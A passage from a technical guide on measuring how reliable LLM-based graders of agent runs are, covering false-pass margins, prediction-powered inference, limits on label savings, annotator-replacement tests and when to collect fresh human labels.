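Suppose people label 100 runs and find 70 failures, of which the grader passed seven. The measured false-pass rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 70) ≈ 0.07,

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 384 labelled failures. If the agent fails 70% of the time, that means labelling about 550 random runs. If it fails 10% of the time, it means about 3,840, so a grader becomes more expensive to check as the agent improves.

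The same formula gives a margin of zero when the grader rejects every labelled failure, which is wrong for a small sample. A better method is to find the highest false-pass rate that would still give the grader a 5% chance of rejecting every failure. With five failures, that rate is 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

| Labelled failures, all rejected | False-pass rate that the record cannot rule out |
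|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Double Ratchet's ten-item anchor contains five failures, so a grader with a perfect score on it could still have a false-pass rate of 45%. The table also assumes a random sample of failures, but Zhang and colleagues describe the anchor's failures as clear, which probably makes them easier to detect than most. Selecting a grader by its anchor score weakens the evidence further. If a search tries twenty graders that each pass 45% of failures, and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one rejects all five.

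Zhang and colleagues argue that their small anchor is robust. When they chose a report grader using random subsets of the anchor, the chosen graders agreed with held-out labels 87% of the time with four items, 88% with six and 87% with eight, compared with 85% with all ten. But as described earlier, choosing a grader was easy for report writing. A few examples may be enough to choose between reasonable graders but too few to measure how often the chosen one is wrong.

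### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how far the grader's average is off, then adjusts the average over a much larger unlabelled sample. Suppose the grader passes 340 of 1,000 unlabelled runs. People label another 100 runs by the same agent and pass 31, while the grader passes 36 of them. The grader has passed five points too many, so the estimate is

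34% − (36% − 31%) = 29%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets. It starts from the human result of 31% and asks whether the labelled sample was typical. The grader passed 36% of the labelled runs but only 34% of the others, so the labelled runs were probably a little easier than average. With the best weight for this grader, about 0.68, the estimate is

31% + 0.68 × (34% − 36%) ≈ 29.6%.

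A useless grader would get a weight of zero, leaving the human result unchanged.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind DecoEvo) gives formulas for the variance of each method. For the running example, with 100 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled runs, these formulas give the following 95% margins of error for the agent's success rate. Each column uses fresh labels for runs by the agent in question.

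| Method | Before the skill was optimised | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.0 points | ±9.0 points |
| Correction formula | ±8.2 | ±18.4 |
| PPI | ±6.8 | ±10.2 |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 | ±8.1 |

After the optimisation, the correction formula would give a developer a margin of error twice as wide as counting the 100 human labels and ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader is equally accurate on good and failed work, and its verdicts are free, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the formula to beat human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, such a grader helps only if the agent's success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough.

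The correction formula has one advantage over PPI. It still works with old labels if the agent's success rate changes but the grader's error rates don't. Suppose the agent's true success rate rises from 30% to 60%, and the grader still passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The reported rate is then 58%, which the formula corrects to 60%. PPI with the old labels would subtract the old four-point overestimate and give 54%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. But if the kinds of failure change too, neither method is reliable with old labels. In the optimised example, they give 56% with the formula and 51% with PPI, although the true rate is 30%.

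PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people have labelled a fresh random sample of the current agent's runs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work of this kind assumes earlier results did not influence which cases people labelled. If a developer sends people only the runs where the grader looked wrong, the ordinary formulas will exaggerate the grader's errors.

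A deliberate sample can work if the developer weights it correctly. With 50 random passes and 50 random fails, as the previous section suggested, the estimated success rate is 0.34 times the share of good work among the passes plus 0.66 times the share of good work among the fails. In the example before optimisation, this gives a margin of about ±5.8 points, slightly narrower than the margin from PPI++ with 100 labels drawn from all runs.

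*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's true-pass and false-pass rates into the estimate from the start. The method can also allow these rates to differ between groups of outputs. This would help if, for example, the grader catches incomplete work but often passes flawed work that looks finished. However, each group would need enough labels of its own.

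### How many labels can a grader save?

For pass or fail verdicts, the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts, *n* human labels are worth at most

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example before optimisation, ρ² is about 0.60, so 100 labels are worth at most 250. After it, ρ² is about 0.21, and they are worth at most 127.

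Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts it uses. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the grader agrees with the truth 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between false passes and false fails. Then ρ² is only 0.20, and 100 labels combined with the grader give at most the precision of about 125 labels alone. The grader's raw agreement is the same as in the 1,000-run example, but here a grader that passed everything would also agree with the truth 90% of the time.

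Dorner and colleagues also tested how much judges save in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, judges more than doubled the value of the labels only in rare cases, when leading models judged much weaker ones. Biased judges can rank models wrongly. If a judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a better model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

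The proof assumes random labels, pass or fail verdicts and an estimate without systematic error. A somewhat weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. The most important assumption for agents is that the judge is no more accurate than the agent. Checking work is often easier than doing it, especially if the grader can run code or query a database, so a grader built on a weaker model may be right more often than the agent, in which case the limit does not apply. Lee and colleagues found that even a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, accurately enough for their correction to beat human labels alone.

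The limit also applies only to estimating an average score, so a grader that saves few labels may still be useful for finding individual failures.

### Can the grader replace a human reviewer?

A developer may want a yes or no answer to whether a grader is good enough to replace a reviewer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. It works as follows:

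1. Leave out one person and compare that person's label on each example with the labels of the others.
2. Compare the model's label with the same remaining labels.
3. Count how often the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
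5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

At least one of the six models they tried passed on nine of ten datasets.

The test shows whether a grader agrees with a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. A grader can pass it and still have a high false-pass rate. Suppose 100 runs include five failures, and three annotators agree on every run. A grader that marks every run as a pass matches them on 95 runs. With an allowance of 0.1, it would pass the test despite missing all five failures. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for cases where one label is much more common than the other.

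*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for datasets where different people label different examples. This version repeatedly draws at least three human labels per example, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement with and without the replacement, after correcting for chance. By default, the model passes only if the evidence shows that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. In the example above, the annotators never disagree, so the allowed increase is zero and the grader that passes everything would fail.

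About 100 examples were often enough for this version of the test. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. That threshold is low enough that Min and colleagues' two TraceDance annotators would have met it with a kappa of 0.31, although they often disagreed about which responses were good.

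Both tests also need at least three labels per example, one more than the two-person review described earlier. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false passes may benefit more from using those extra labels on additional failed runs.

### Repeated use wears out a labelled set

A labelled set becomes less informative each time someone uses its result to choose or revise a grader. Suppose twenty graders are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. On 100 labelled runs, the best of them will typically score about 95% by luck. A developer who keeps that grader and reports its score will overstate its accuracy by about five points.

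Revising a grader after each result can leak the labels. A developer who has the runs but not the labels could change the grader's verdict on one run at a time and see whether the total score rises or falls. For a set of 100 runs, about 100 tests would reveal every label. Few people would do this on purpose, but an automatic search that keeps every edit that raises the score does something similar.

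Limiting the number of tests and the detail of the results slows this down. A grader must reject all of 59 labelled failures to rule out a false-pass rate of 5% or more, as in the earlier table. If a developer tests twenty graders fixed in advance and wants the same confidence in all of them together, each must reject all of 117. The developer might instead test ten graders in turn, revising each after learning only whether the last one passed. Depending on the results, this could involve any of 1,023 different graders, and covering all of them takes 194 failures. Reporting exact scores would require still more failures, because scores reveal more than a pass or fail.

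There are several ways to keep a test clean:

- **Fresh labels** remove the effects of earlier choices and also reflect how the current agent fails. They cost the most.
- **Limited tests** make one set last longer, but its examples still become outdated as the agent changes.
- **Rotation** uses a different set in each period and then releases the old one for development. A developer can label all the sets at once, but those used later will then come from an old agent.
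- **A final set used once** gives a clean result at the end. If the result is bad and the developer revises the grader, the next version needs a new final set.

It is sensible to develop graders on old labels, test them only a few times on a recent held-out set, and keep a final set for the grader version that people will rely on. The final set should come from the final agent's work. The holder of the labels should also decide in advance what result is good enough, so that nobody lowers the standard after a disappointing score.

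### When to label again

If only the grader changes, the developer can rerun it on stored runs without new human labels, because the correct verdicts for those runs have not changed. If only the agent changes, the grader's error rates need checking on the agent's new work, even if the grader's instructions stay the same.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The grader's instructions, code or model change | Rerun it on stored labelled runs. Label new runs if the old labels guided the change. |
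| The agent's skills, prompt, tools or model change | Label a random sample of the new agent's runs before correcting its score. |
| Users bring new kinds of task, or new kinds of failure appear | Label a new random sample, with extra runs from the new group. |
| No known change | Label a small random sample at regular intervals. |
| Someone will publish the score or rely on it for a release | Use the final set once. |

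The Spider experiments show why the second row matters. Agreement fell from 85% with the first prompt to 50% with the second, so an accuracy estimate from the first would have been far too high for the second.

A routine check can be small if it only needs to catch a large change. With 20 labelled failures, a developer could raise an alarm when the grader passes five or more. If the agent fails 70% of its runs, finding 20 failures takes about 29 random runs. The check would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if the false-pass rate is still 10%, and would detect a rise to 40% 95% of the time. It would detect a rise to 20% only 37% of the time. Detecting that smaller rise 90% of the time would take about 100 failures.

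A loop that rewrites an agent's skills in every round changes the agent too often for people to label each version. The developer can instead freeze the agent and grader at set points, as Iacob and colleagues do with their graders, and label a sample at each point. The developer can still use scores from the rounds in between to guide the search, but should not treat them as measurements of how well the agent works.
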